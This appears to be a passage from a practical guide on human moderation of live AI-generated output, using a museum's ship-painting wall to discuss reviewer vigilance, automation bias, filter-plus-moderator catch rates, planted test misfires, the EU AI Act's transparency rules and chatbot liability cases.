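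A fall in the catch rate can have two causes, which call for different remedies. The moderator may have become worse at telling misfires from good outputs, or may simply want more evidence before pressing "block". Klein and Feltmate (2025), in *The vigilance decrement*, trace how researchers since the 1960s have separated the two with signal detection theory. Its usual measure of the ability to tell them apart is

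d′ = z(r) − z(f),

where r is the catch rate, f is the false-block rate and z converts each rate into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. A moderator who catches 90% of misfires and blocks 5% of good outputs has a d′ of 2.93. If the catch rate falls to 80% and the false-block rate to 2%, d′ is 2.90, which is almost the same. That moderator can still see the difference but has become more reluctant to act on it. Clearer instructions might fix this, whereas a moderator whose d′ has dropped needs a rest, a better screen or more time per picture. *Beyond detection rate* argues that studies of attention often mislead because they report only the detection rate. A museum that records only its moderators' catches would have the same problem.

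### Why rare misfires are harder to catch

Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues reported in 2005 that people miss more targets when targets are rare. Volunteers searched cluttered pictures resembling X-rayed luggage. They missed 7% of the targets when half the pictures contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. The volunteers could look at each picture for as long as they liked, so this problem also affects moderators who hold outputs for approval.

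Wolfe later tested the effect on professionals at work. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, slipped 100 old mammograms, 50 of which showed cancer, into a hospital's normal breast-screening workload over nine months. Even with these additions, only about 1% of the mammograms that the 14 radiologists read showed cancer. Six of the radiologists later read only those 100 in a single session, so the rate was 50%.

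The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers during normal work and 12% in the laboratory session. Many of the cancers missed at work were not especially hard to see, since seven of the 15 were found by all six readers in the session. The two conditions differed in setting as well as in how rare cancer was. But the radiologists had more reason to be careful in the clinic, where they believed they were reading real patients' scans.

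*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people became much more reluctant to report one, but their ability to tell targets from other items did not reliably change. Professionals were no less affected than novices. Smaller studies tended to report larger effects, which suggests that journals may have favoured striking results and that the true effect is smaller.

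A museum that improves its model may therefore find that its moderator catches a smaller share of the remaining misfires. Improving the model is still worthwhile because fewer misfires would get through in total. At the rates in Wolfe's experiment, a moderator would miss 16 misfires in every 1,000 outputs if 10% of outputs were misfires, and 3 if 1% were.

The effect is hard to remove. Wolfe's team tried seven remedies, including forcing people to respond more slowly and having two people search together. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, only a burst of trials with frequent targets and feedback helped, and it also raised false alarms.

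Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, spread the extra targets through the work instead. They asked 102 students to search for a letter T among shapes like the letter L. Only 10% of the displays contained a T. Adding 50 trials with feedback helped students find more of the real targets, whether the extra trials came in one block or at random moments, and false alarms stayed rare. In a second experiment, students looked for both a T and an O, and the benefit for each letter depended on how often it appeared in the extra trials. So a museum that tests its moderators only with offensive emblems should not expect them to get better at spotting wrong dates.

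Feedback can also do harm. Caruso and colleagues found that telling people after every trial whether they had been right made them even more reluctant to report rare targets. Nearly all of that feedback confirms that nothing was there. Moderators should therefore hear about the planted misfires they caught or missed, but a "correct" message after every harmless ship would mostly remind them how unlikely a misfire is.

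### Trust in the machine's suggestion

A moderator often sees the filter's verdict beside the output. Automation bias is the tendency to accept such a verdict despite evidence against it. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

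| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings with a right suggestion | Correct ratings with a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The researchers supplied the suggestions rather than taking them from a working product, so these figures do not predict the error rate in a hospital, but they show that knowing the job gives only partial protection. Training in AI may not be enough either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan with 20 hours of training in using AI and evaluating its output. They diagnosed six written cases and could choose to consult ChatGPT's recommendations. Doctors whose recommendations contained planted errors in three cases scored 73.3% on average,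 compared with 84.9% for those who received unaltered recommendations.

A wrong answer can be harder to reject when evidence seems to support it. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 doctors answered questions about skin disease, then saw an AI answer with its sources and could change their own. In 48 cases, the doctor was right at first and the AI was wrong. Doctors kept their own answer in 23 of the 25 cases where they thought none of the sources supported the AI, but in only 8 of the 23 where they thought at least one did.

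The numbers are small, and the comparison is not randomised because the doctors judged the sources for themselves. Still, it suggests that if a museum's software attaches a catalogue entry to each caption, the moderator needs to check that the entry contains the date, not just that it exists.

In the same study, the AI's suggestions also helped, which is a reason to keep them. They corrected 110 wrong answers and spoiled 23 right ones, raising the doctors' accuracy from 70.8% to 82.6%. A museum could try to get both independent judgment and the filter's help by having the moderator decide first and showing the filter's score only if the two disagree. This takes longer, so it suits captions better than a rush of 33 pictures. Hiding only the green "safe" marks would achieve little, because moderators would soon learn that no red mark means the filter rated the item safe.

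A second opinion can also help. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* describes a trial with 72 doctors trained in AI, in which half the AI recommendations again contained errors. Some doctors also saw the AI's score on a standard test and a traffic-light rating averaged from three other models. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than doctors who saw only the recommendations. For the museum, such a rating would be most useful if it came from a checker that doesn't share the first filter's weaknesses.

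### Doctors who checked AI-written messages

The closest evidence on reviewing a language model's drafts comes from a 2025 simulation described in Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*. Twenty primary care doctors in the Baltimore–Washington area each reviewed and edited 18 AI-written replies to patients, four of which contained serious errors. One reply misspelled the name of a medicine, another gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination, a third overlooked urgent signs of a possible blood clot, and the fourth mistook a child's diabetic emergency for a stomach bug.

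Each error was missed by at least 65% of the doctors. Between 35% and 45% sent each faulty message unedited, and only one doctor corrected all four. Yet 90% said they trusted the AI's performance, and 75% believed the drafts were safe to use.

No direct repeat of this simulation seems to have appeared by late 2026, but other studies have found somewhat higher catch rates. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) collect several results in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*. In one 2026 study, clinicians with the source document in front of them noticed 50.4% of the omissions in a text. In another, 12 radiologists looking for missing words caught 61.8% on average, with individual rates from 42% to 92%. Because individuals vary so widely, a museum needs to test each moderator instead of relying on a published average.

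Fan and Chang (2026), in *Telling Students to Evaluate Does Not Make It Happen*, gave students in China an AI-written report of about 1,200 words with 12 planted errors, including invented citations and conclusions that contradicted the data. An error counted as caught only if the student explained what was wrong. Among the 639 students who finished at the main site, satisfaction with the work was almost unrelated to how many errors they caught. A moderator's feeling that a shift went well may be an equally poor measure of how much bad output they caught.

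Review can work much better when errors are common. *For the Record*, a review of voice technology in healthcare, reports that human checking reduced the share of speech-recognition notes with clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8%. Someone who finds a serious mistake in most notes has reason to keep reading carefully. In *Trusted but Not Fully Verified*, a survey of clinicians who use generative AI, respondents said they checked about 70% of the text the AI drafted. Those who trusted it more checked less, while those who had seen it make errors checked more.

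Like moderators, doctors checking their inboxes read fluent text that someone else's software wrote, most of it is fine, and approving it takes one keystroke. In the simulation, 22% of the messages contained an error, compared with perhaps 1% of outputs in a live public system. Moderators could therefore do worse than the doctors did, because they would see errors less often. They may also have only a few seconds to check each output while a show goes on in front of them.

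Other differences favour the moderator. An extremist emblem is easier to recognise than an early sign of diabetes, and moderation is the moderator's main job, while a doctor answers messages between patients. The doctors also knew that no real patient would receive the replies, which may have made them less careful. The doctors' results are a reasonable warning about false captions, which a moderator can catch only by knowing or checking the facts. They are much less relevant to obscene pictures and can't be used to estimate how often moderators miss them.

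### What a filter and a moderator catch together

Suppose, for illustration, that a system produces 5,000 outputs in a week and 1% of them, or 50, are misfires. A filter that stops 80% leaves 10. A moderator who catches 70% of those leaves 3 for the audience to see. In general, the number of misfires that get through is

N × p × (1 − a) × (1 − r),

where N is the number of outputs, p is the share that are misfires, a is the filter's catch rate and r is the moderator's catch rate on whatever the filter misses.

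The last part of that definition matters because the misfires that get past a filter may be subtle ones that people also miss, such as an emblem half hidden in a ship's rigging. If the moderator catches only 40% of them, 6 get through instead of 3.

| Arrangement | Misfires the moderator faces | Misfires the audience sees |
|---|---|---|
| Filter alone | None | 10 |
| Moderator alone, catching 70% | 50 | 15 |
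| Both, with the moderator still catching 70% | 10 | 3 |
| Both, with the moderator catching 40% of the filter's misses | 10 | 6 |

A museum could easily overlook this drop. A moderator might catch 31 of the 40 misfires that the filter would have stopped but only 4 of the 10 that it misses. If the museum tests the moderator with all 50, it will measure a catch rate of 70% and expect 3 misfires a week to get past the moderator, when the actual number is 6. It should test with misfires that have already passed the filter.

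The filter also reduces the share of misfires among the outputs the moderator sees, from one in 100 to about one in 500. The rare-target effect could therefore lower the moderator's catch rate, even if the remaining misfires are no harder to see. In this example, the combination still beats either check alone, but by less than the simple multiplication suggests.

With 6 misfires getting through each week, the museum could hire a second moderator or tighten the filter. If the second moderator catches 40% of what the first one misses, 3.6 get through. If a stricter filter stops 90% of misfires and the first moderator still catches 40% of the rest, 3 get through. But if the stricter filter's false-block rate rises from 1% to 3%, the museum loses 99 more good outputs a week to stop 3 more misfires, or 33 good outputs per misfire. Given the relative harms used to set the earlier review threshold,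 that is worthwhile for extremist emblems but not for crooked funnels.

A second moderator may also miss what the first one missed, particularly if both learned the job from the same examples. Becker and colleagues report that experiments differ on how much a second searcher helps with rare targets. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planting known targets in the work did not improve detection more than having two people screen everything, so planted tests are not a substitute for a second moderator.

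Several AI checkers used together can also miss errors. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran the papers through several models and two commercial reviewing tools. The best single system caught 71 errors, and all of them together caught 93. In the seven cases that every system missed, Litvak had deleted information instead of inserting a mistake. The experiment did not measure false alarms, which would probably increase as a deployer added checkers.

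Fox and colleagues found that models that check medical notes are also worse at catching omissions than additions or alterations. They showed each model a sound note and a flawed copy and counted how often it gave the flawed copy a lower score. Guessing would give 50%. The models scored 79% to 94% when the flaw was an addition or alteration, but only 50% to 63% when something was missing. Rewording the question did not produce a usable check, but listing the facts that should be in the note and then looking for each one helped.

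Doctors in the 2025 message study, however, caught omissions about as often as other errors, though they caught few of either. When a caption must include a safety warning or a lender's name, the museum should give both the software and the moderator a list of the required items.

### The strain of reviewing disturbing material

Moderators see the output they keep from the audience. On a museum wall, this may be a few crude drawings a week, but a public chat or livestream can attract people who try to produce abuse all day.

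Looking at pleasant pictures during breaks did little to reduce moderators' stress in Cook and Cai's *Awe Versus Aww* (2022). More than 300 experienced moderators judged 200 invented social media posts, and some of them saw baby animals or beautiful landscapes during breaks. People who had worked as moderators for longer had stronger negative feelings, and Cook and Cai think this accumulated distress probably cancelled out most of the pictures' benefit. The experiment compared kinds of break, so it does not show that breaks themselves are useless.

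Changing how the material looks has better support. *HateBuffer* (2025), a paper on protecting moderators from hate speech, summarises earlier experiments in which greyscale and blurring of images led to more positive emotional responses without making moderators less accurate. Distress fell further when moderators could lift the blur where they needed to see more.

*Mitigating Viewer Impact from Disturbing Imagery using AI Filters* (2023) tested several visual effects on disturbing pictures. Blurring only part of a picture reduced negative feelings by about 26% on average, and 96% of participants could still tell what it showed, mainly from the parts left clear. However, moderating a picture is harder than recognising what it shows, and *Leveraging Large-scale Multimedia Datasets to Refine Content Moderation Models* (2022) warns that blurring can hide the information a moderator needs.

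This is a particular risk for the harbour wall, where the worst output may be a small emblem on a sail. A blurred thumbnail could look like an ordinary ship. Greyscale keeps the emblem's shape but removes the colours that might have helped the moderator notice it. If the museum blurs only the pictures that its filter flags as sexual or violent, it should require the moderator to reveal the whole picture before approving it. The moderator could still reject a picture without revealing it. Each reveal takes time, so the museum should measure review times with the blur switched on.

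Mackworth's experiment supports rotating moderators frequently to keep them alert, but it provides no evidence about distress. If four moderators take turns, each sees about a quarter of the disturbing pictures, but the team still sees the same number. Rotation probably protects people best when their other duties, such as welcoming visitors, involve no disturbing material. Moderators should also be able to hand over a picture without giving a reason, and to get professional help after a bad shift. A stricter filter can spare them some of the disturbing pictures if they don't have to review everything it blocks.

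### Rehearsals and planted misfires

A museum can learn much more from its own tests than from research on mammograms. It should first hold a rehearsal with people like the expected visitors, because staff tend to draw sensible ships. If schools will use the exhibit, the museum should invite a class. It should also ask a few people to try to get something rude onto the wall. The rehearsal should be as busy as the busiest real hour and last as long as a real shift. Otherwise, the museum won't see how long the queue gets or whether moderators' attention declines.

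The rehearsal shows which misfires occur and how often, but it will probably contain too few to measure what share moderators catch, so the museum needs to plant some. Airports do this with software that inserts a fake gun or explosive into the X-ray image of a traveller's bag. According to Becker and colleagues, screeners learn that the object was a test as soon as they spot it. In the US, screeners whose results fall below the monthly standard must take more training.

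The planted misfires should cover all four kinds and include real outputs from earlier rehearsals, especially ones that the filter missed. The museum should replace them regularly, since a moderator who has seen an emblem once will recognise it. The museum should also plant strange but acceptable ships, or a moderator could get a perfect score by blocking everything unusual.

Moderators should know that tests take place, but not when. The software must keep every planted misfire from reaching the public, whatever key the moderator presses. Before the first live test, a technician should approve a harmless planted item to check that it stays off the wall.

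Choosing how often to plant misfires is difficult because rarer misfires make a test more realistic but also longer. Evans and colleagues spread 100 mammograms over nine months because packing them together would have made cancers seem common and the radiologists look better than they were. If 1% of outputs are planted misfires, a test with 60 of them requires about 6,000 outputs. At 4 seconds per review, that is nearly seven hours of work, which a museum can fit into a few rehearsals. At one misfire in 500 outputs, the test would take more than 33 hours. A museum that can't spare the time can plant misfires more often, but it should treat the resulting catch rate as optimistic.

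For every output, the system should log:

- the filter's score and decision
- when the output reached the moderator and when the moderator decided
- whether the moderator approved, blocked or changed it
- whether anyone overrode the filter or the moderator, and why
- whether it was a planted test

The museum can read the delay directly from these records. It should look at the slowest twentieth of reviews as well as the average, because a few minutes of severe backlog may barely change the average. To estimate the false-block rate, a second person can review a sample of blocked outputs the next day, without seeing who blocked them. The museum should also check how often moderators override the filter. If they reverse most of its blocks, the filter is probably too strict, and if they never reverse one, they may be accepting its decisions without checking the output.

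Sampling is less useful for finding misses. If 3 misfires get through in 5,000 outputs, a random sample of 500 will usually contain none of them, so a sample without misfires is weak evidence that the moderator is catching them. The museum should still take the sample, since it may reveal a kind of misfire that nobody thought to plant.

### What a perfect score in 60 tests proves

Suppose a moderator catches all 60 planted misfires. The true miss rate could still be above zero, because a moderator who misses a few in a hundred will sometimes catch 60 in a row. If m is the true miss rate and each test is independent, the chance of a perfect score is (1 − m)⁶⁰. The highest miss rate that the test leaves plausible at 95% confidence is the one at which this chance falls to 5%:

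(1 − m)⁶⁰ = 0.05, so m = 1 − 0.05^(1/60) ≈ 4.9%.

A quick approximation is to divide 3 by the number of tests, which gives 5%. The limit rises quickly when the moderator misses some.

| Misses in 60 tests | Measured miss rate | Upper limit at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 4.9% |
| 1 | 1.7% | 7.7% |
| 3 | 5% | 12.4% |
| 6 | 10% | 18.8% |

To show that the miss rate is below 1%, the museum would need 299 tests without a miss. If 60 tests are split evenly among four kinds of misfire, each kind gets only 15, so even if the moderator catches all 15 harmful outputs, the miss rate for harmful outputs could still be as high as 18%. A museum that mainly fears harmful outputs should use all 60 tests on them, then check the other kinds with a smaller set.

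The calculation also assumes that planted misfires resemble real ones and that the moderator works as carefully on an ordinary day as in rehearsal. Combining four moderators' results gives a figure for the team, which could hide one person who misses a third of the misfires. The museum can use the combined figure to decide whether to open, but it needs enough tests of each person to identify anyone who is struggling.

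### Deciding whether to open

The museum should write down its limits before it runs the test or sells tickets, so that neither a disappointing result nor ticket sales can influence them. The limit for harmful output should be a number of incidents, because a miss rate alone doesn't show how many harmful outputs the public will see.

For example, if one ship in 1,000 carries an extremist emblem and the wall shows 1,000 ships a day, the model produces about one emblem a day. A filter that stops 80% lets one through to the moderator about every five days. If the moderator misses 4.9% of these, the public would see an emblem about once in 100 days, compared with about once in eight days at a miss rate of 60%. A museum might accept the first risk if it can clear the wall in seconds, but its director probably wouldn't accept the second.

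When a result is over the limit, the pattern of the errors suggests what to change.

| Test result | Response |
|---|---|
| The moderator catches enough when the gallery is quiet but not when it is busy | Add a moderator for busy periods |
| The catch rate falls late in the shift | Add staff so that people can swap every half hour |
| Reviews take longer than visitors will wait | Add staff, or hold fewer low-risk outputs |
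| Many misfires of a kind that software can recognise reach the moderator | Make the filter stricter, then measure the false-block rate again |
| The moderator misses wrong dates even with plenty of time | Bring in someone who knows the subject, or remove dates from the captions |
| The filter and the moderator both miss the same kind of harmful output | Do not open with the function that produces it |
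| The stop control fails, or a planted misfire reaches the wall | Do not open |

If a moderator misses the same emblem in a quiet room with a minute to look at it, more staff will not help. If the filter also gives that emblem the same score as an ordinary flag, a stricter filter will not help either. The museum should then disable the feature, for example by having the model paint every sail plain white, and open with the rest.

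After any change, the museum has to repeat the test with new planted misfires. It should also repeat it when a supplier updates the model or the filter, because misfires that the filter used to stop may start to reach the moderator. Once the exhibit is open, the museum can plant a few misfires a week to check whether the catch rate is holding up, although at five a week another 60 would take 12 weeks. If a moderator misses even one emblem in that time, the museum should examine the shift in which it happened, including how long the moderator had been at the desk and how many ships were waiting.

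## Telling the audience, and who is responsible

The harbour museum still has to write the sign beside the tablet where visitors draw their ships. The museum could disclose that a computer program makes the paintings, that staff select or edit them, or that staff may read what visitors type. A deployer may need to disclose one of these without the others. At an improvised show, for example, a curator may choose every AI line while the audience types nothing. A private chatbot may have no moderator, but its owner may keep the conversations for employees to read later.

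### What each statement changes

Visitors who know that a program produced the caption and the picture have a reason to doubt the dates, and they won't mistake an invented captain for a real one. But a label that says only "AI-generated" can mislead. In 2024 Sacha Altay and Fabrizio Gilardi published experiments in which nearly 5,000 people in the US and UK judged news headlines. Labelling a headline "AI-generated" made people rate it as less accurate, whether it was true or false and whether a human or an AI had written it. The researchers traced this to participants' assumption that AI had written the labelled headlines with no human supervision.

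Telling people about the moderator corrects that assumption but can make them trust the output too much. "Checked by our staff" suggests somebody looked up the date. If the moderator spends four seconds on each ship and mainly looks for extremist emblems, the museum should tell visitors what the check covers. In a theatre, the same disclosure affects how much of the humour people credit to the model. *Xanadu* explained its curation only within the story, which left some spectators to guess.

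People need to be told before they type that someone may read their words, so that they can decide what to leave out. A child might type only "my grandpa's boat", or might add his grandfather's full name and the illness he died of. A label on the output can wait until the ship appears.

The museum could cover all three in a few lines: "A computer program paints your ship and writes the caption. Our staff see your drawing and your words, and check that the result suits the gallery. They don't check every fact, so tell us if something looks wrong."

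### What Article 50 requires

Article 50 of the AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, has made some of this a legal duty since 2 August 2026. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain how the Commission interprets the article. They are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the law means.

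A system that interacts directly with people must inform them that they are dealing with AI, at the latest when the interaction begins. A sentence in the terms and conditions is not enough. The duty falls on the provider, which is whoever develops the system, or has it developed, and runs it under their own name. A museum that commissions its own wall may therefore be both provider and deployer. If someone submits one drawing and the system returns one painting, that would probably count as an interaction, since the guidelines include single exchanges. Providers can skip the notice where the AI is obvious, but the guidelines largely rule out this exception for systems that the general public, including children, can use.

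Employing a moderator doesn't remove this duty. The European Commission does not accept "the mere possibility for humans to intervene or review" as a way around it, but its guidelines make an exception for AI drafts that a person has properly reviewed and sent as the main party to the conversation. A shop assistant who corrects a drafted reply and sends it as their own message would qualify. The museum's moderator probably would not, because visitors interact with the wall and not with the moderator.

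Providers must also put a machine-readable mark in generated content so that software can detect its origin. Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026) explains that systems on the market before 2 August had until 2 December to comply. That extension came from an amending law, which took effect on 27 July according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. The law did not postpone the duty to tell people that they are interacting with AI.

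Deployers have a separate duty to label deepfakes, meaning images, sound or video that resemble real or plausible things and would falsely seem authentic. An image of a lopsided steamer in the style of an oil painting is unlikely to qualify, but a realistic photograph of the museum's founder on the quay would. If a deepfake is part of an evidently artistic or fictional work, the deployer may disclose it in a way that doesn't spoil the work. A theatre, for example, might disclose it in the programme. Under the guidelines, a work that both informs and entertains needs the standard label, because its informative side takes priority. The museum's talking captain is an invented character who describes real shipwrecks, so a realistic video version of him would be safer with the standard label.

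None of these duties requires a deployer to reveal that a person selects the output. They also don't cover a worker who answers in a synthetic voice while customers believe they are talking to a machine, which is closer to what Presto did with its drive-through orders. Other laws can apply to misleading statements about how a service works.

### When human review replaces the label

Article 50 also requires deployers to label AI-generated text they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest. Public interest is broad and includes health, safety, the environment and scientific or cultural developments that people might debate. It probably covers a caption about the harbour's growing flood risk but not one about a child's boat.

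The deployer can leave the label off if the text has had human review or editorial control and a person or organisation holds editorial responsibility for publishing it. Under the European Commission's standards, someone with relevant knowledge must deliberately examine the substance, including checking the facts. Spell-checking, automated checks, cursory approval and the mere existence of an editorial policy don't count. Whoever holds editorial responsibility must also carry the ultimate legal responsibility, and the public should be able to find out who they are and how to contact them. The exception no longer applies if AI substantively rewrites the text after approval.

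A moderator who approves a caption in four seconds has almost certainly not met this standard. If checking each caption's facts takes two minutes and the wall produces 12 captions a minute, the museum would need 24 people working without a pause to avoid a label of two or three words. The label is the obvious choice for live text. The exception suits slower output, such as a daily post that a historian has time to check.

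The exception also depends on the review process rather than the accuracy of the published text. The doctors who missed most of the planted errors in AI-written messages had the relevant knowledge and read the text. A deployer whose reviewers were just as fallible could still publish without a label. Readers would then get no warning about text that might be no more accurate than labelled text. The guidelines reduce this risk by requiring real fact-checking, but they don't set a minimum share of errors that reviewers must catch.

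Deployers can use a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply with Article 50. Its signatories commit to having a policy for human review before publication and someone who holds editorial responsibility, according to IRIS Legal Observations' *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*. The Commission has confirmed that the code is adequate, according to Faegre Drinker's *EU AI Act* (2026). Breaking Article 50 can cost a company up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small and medium-sized companies.

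### Why Article 14 rarely applies

Article 14 of the AI Act sets a stronger rule on human oversight, but only for high-risk systems. These systems must let the people overseeing them understand their limits, stay alert to automation bias, override outputs and stop the system. High-risk systems are those used for listed purposes such as hiring, education and policing, or as safety components of certain regulated products. Systems used for a museum's painted harbour, a comedy show or burger orders are not normally high-risk. The museum's wall could become high-risk if the museum added software that inferred visitors' emotions from their faces.

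The legislators wanted the strictest duties to apply where AI can affect someone's safety or rights, such as access to a job. This leaves a gap for live public systems, which can show a slur to thousands of people without making a decision about any of them. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the amending law also postponed the deadlines for high-risk systems to 2027 and 2028. A museum can still use Article 14 as a free checklist.

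### Who answers for what the system tells people

The best-known decision is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small claim decided by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had died in November 2022, asked the airline's website chatbot about bereavement fares. It answered that customers could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even if they had already travelled. The answer linked to a page that ruled out applications after travel, and the airline refused the refund.

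Moffatt had to show that Air Canada owed him a duty of care, that the information was misleading and given negligently, and that relying on it was reasonable and caused a loss. The airline argued in effect that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and held that a company is responsible for everything on its website, whether it comes from a static page or a chatbot. It also saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of the site against another. It awarded C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees.

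The ruling doesn't bind other courts, and it doesn't settle how much care would have been enough. Air Canada gave no information about how its chatbot worked, so the tribunal had no evidence of testing or review to assess.

German courts have reached similar results. In September 2025 a Hamburg court issued an interim order against xAI after Grok's public account made a false claim about how the campaign group Campact was funded. On 12 May 2026 the Higher Regional Court of Hamm ruled against Aesthetify, a beauty-treatment company whose chatbot had wrongly described its two managing doctors as medical specialists. Härting's *A chatbot gone astray* explains that the court treated the chatbot's answers as the company's own conduct.

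Aesthetify had argued that the chatbot worked autonomously. But after a consumer group complained, the company switched the chatbot off, gave it a new instruction and added a filter for the German word for "specialist". The court took this as evidence that the company had been able to control the chatbot all along. The case continued despite these changes because Aesthetify had refused to sign a binding promise not to repeat the claims. The court allowed an appeal.

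Two weeks later, LG München I (2026), a regional court in Munich, ruled on Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above search results. The summaries had linked a publishing house to subscription traps and other shady practices, apparently by confusing it with other companies. The court held that the summaries were Google's own content, so Google could not rely on the legal protections for companies that store or find other people's material. ASIS International reports that a notice advising users to check the answers did not protect Google, and that Google will appeal.

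American law is less settled. In May 2025 a Georgia court dismissed radio host Mark Walters's defamation claim against OpenAI over a false ChatGPT answer. The person who received the answer had not believed it, and the court gave weight to OpenAI's warnings and its efforts to reduce errors. DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) found no decided US case like *Moffatt* as of June 2026. It also describes a 2025 California law that stops defendants from arguing that an AI system "autonomously caused the harm", although they can still dispute causation and foreseeability.

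The Walters case suggests that a warning can sometimes help, but it concerned a general chatbot and a reader who had reason to doubt the answer. A museum label carries more authority, so a museum would find it harder to argue that nobody should have believed the label.

### Whether reviewing output increases liability

A deployer's lawyer might advise against having a moderator, on the theory that whoever reviews content becomes responsible for it. This theory comes from disputes over users' posts. In 1995 a New York court treated the online service Prodigy as a publisher of its users' messages, partly because it moderated them. An earlier ruling had spared its competitor CompuServe, which did not moderate. Congress removed that penalty for moderating a year later with Section 230, which protects online services from most liability for what other people post. *If an AI Chatbot Misleads You,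 Who Is to Blame?* (Schneier and Sanders, 2026) places the Munich ruling in this decades-old argument about different kinds of information distributor.

The theory fits a live public system poorly. Prodigy could have remained a mere carrier of other people's words, but the museum's own system generates both the image of the ship and its caption. In the Hamm and Munich cases, the companies were responsible even though nobody had reviewed the answers, so going without a moderator did not protect them.

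Review can still create evidence against a deployer, because some claims depend on what the defendant knew. Under US defamation law, for instance, a public figure has to prove that the defendant knew a statement was false or recklessly disregarded the truth. If a moderator's note reads "probably wrong, but funny" and the deployer displays the caption anyway, the note could help prove recklessness. Promising that staff verify every caption adds another risk, because visitors may rely on that promise.

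The opposite argument is that a deployer who could easily have checked and didn't was negligent. In the 1947 American case *United States v. Carroll Towing*, a barge broke loose in New York harbour and sank while the employee who should have been aboard was away. Judge Learned Hand reasoned that an owner is negligent for not taking a precaution if its burden is less than the probability of the accident multiplied by the harm.

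The museum's earlier threshold for review works in much the same way. By that threshold, the museum would look careless if it didn't review a ship with a 0.2% chance of carrying an emblem, but nobody could reasonably demand a review for a 1% chance of a crooked funnel. Courts seldom do this calculation, and many outside the US ask more loosely what a careful person would have done, but writing it down would help the museum explain its choice.

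The Munich court also found Google "certainly capable" of comparing a summary with its sources, according to PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich*. The publisher's lawyers had complained by letter and email on 2 February. Google replied that it could not process the email and pointed them to an online form, and they submitted the complaint again. On 24 February, Google asked for more information. A deployer that ignores a specific complaint is in a worse position than one that never heard of the error, so the museum needs a monitored address for complaints.

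The case for reviewing is stronger. Review prevents some of the falsehoods that lead to claims, and where liability depends on reasonable care, it gives the deployer evidence of that care. Where fault is irrelevant, as with German orders to stop repeating a false statement, review helps only by preventing the statement. None of these cases involved a deployer with a live moderator, so nobody knows how much credit a court would give a deployer whose moderator was careful but missed the error.

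### People reading private conversations

*Inside ‘Project Lily’* (Cox, 2026) reported in September that OpenAI was hiring hundreds of contractors to read real ChatGPT conversations and rate the replies, partly to make the chatbot less flattering and less likely to present itself as human. The contractors don't see usernames, and OpenAI tries to remove personal information first, but it acknowledged that sensitive details can get through. Anthropic confirmed that it also uses human review. The dispute continued into November, when the public radio programme *Here & Now* covered the privacy questions (WKNO, *OpenAI's effort to use human reviewers to evaluate ChatGPT raises privacy questions*, 2026).

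The main objection to having contractors review ChatGPT conversations is that users didn't expect it. People use ChatGPT as a therapist or a friend, and one person who works with the conversations told Cox that users would not imagine a contractor analysing them. Removing names gives only limited protection, because an account of someone's divorce, job and home town may still identify them. The argument in favour is that human ratings help correct faults that can hurt users, such as flattery. That supports reviewing conversations, but it doesn't justify leaving users unaware of the review.

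These contractors evaluate the model by reading past conversations to improve later answers, so the company can take a sample, remove personal details and leave out anyone who objects. They can't stop a bad reply from reaching the person who asked. A live moderator has to see the words immediately and mostly in full, because a name that software has blacked out might be what makes a caption cruel. If every output needs approval, visitors who object to a moderator reading theirs can only choose not to take part.

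Moderators usually intrude less when the output appears on a gallery wall, because visitors expect the result to be public. Rejected inputs are an exception, since a moderator may read a message about a family quarrel that never reaches the wall, and it may stay in the log for years. A customer disputing a bill in a private chat expects even less exposure, so a shop that lets workers watch or take over the chat should tell customers at the start.

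Constantin (2026), in *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations*, notes that Europe's top court has made the company that collects the data responsible for informing users. A museum therefore can't leave this notice to the agency that supplies its moderators. It should also collect less data, by having no field for surnames. For testing, the museum can keep logs of scores, times and decisions for months, while deleting visitors' words within days unless they belong to an incident. If it later wants to train a model on this data, that is a new purpose, and it should tell visitors first.

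### The moderator's position

When something bad gets through, the easiest person to blame is whoever pressed "approve". In 2019 the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish called people in this position a "moral crumple zone". A human operator can absorb the blame for a system they barely controlled, just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

After an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, safety investigators faulted the driver for looking at her phone instead of monitoring the car. They also faulted Uber for supervising its drivers poorly and doing too little about the complacency that automation encourages. Prosecutors did not charge Uber, and the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. She had made a serious mistake, but when a moderator misses an emblem while looking straight at the queue, trying harder might not have prevented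 it.

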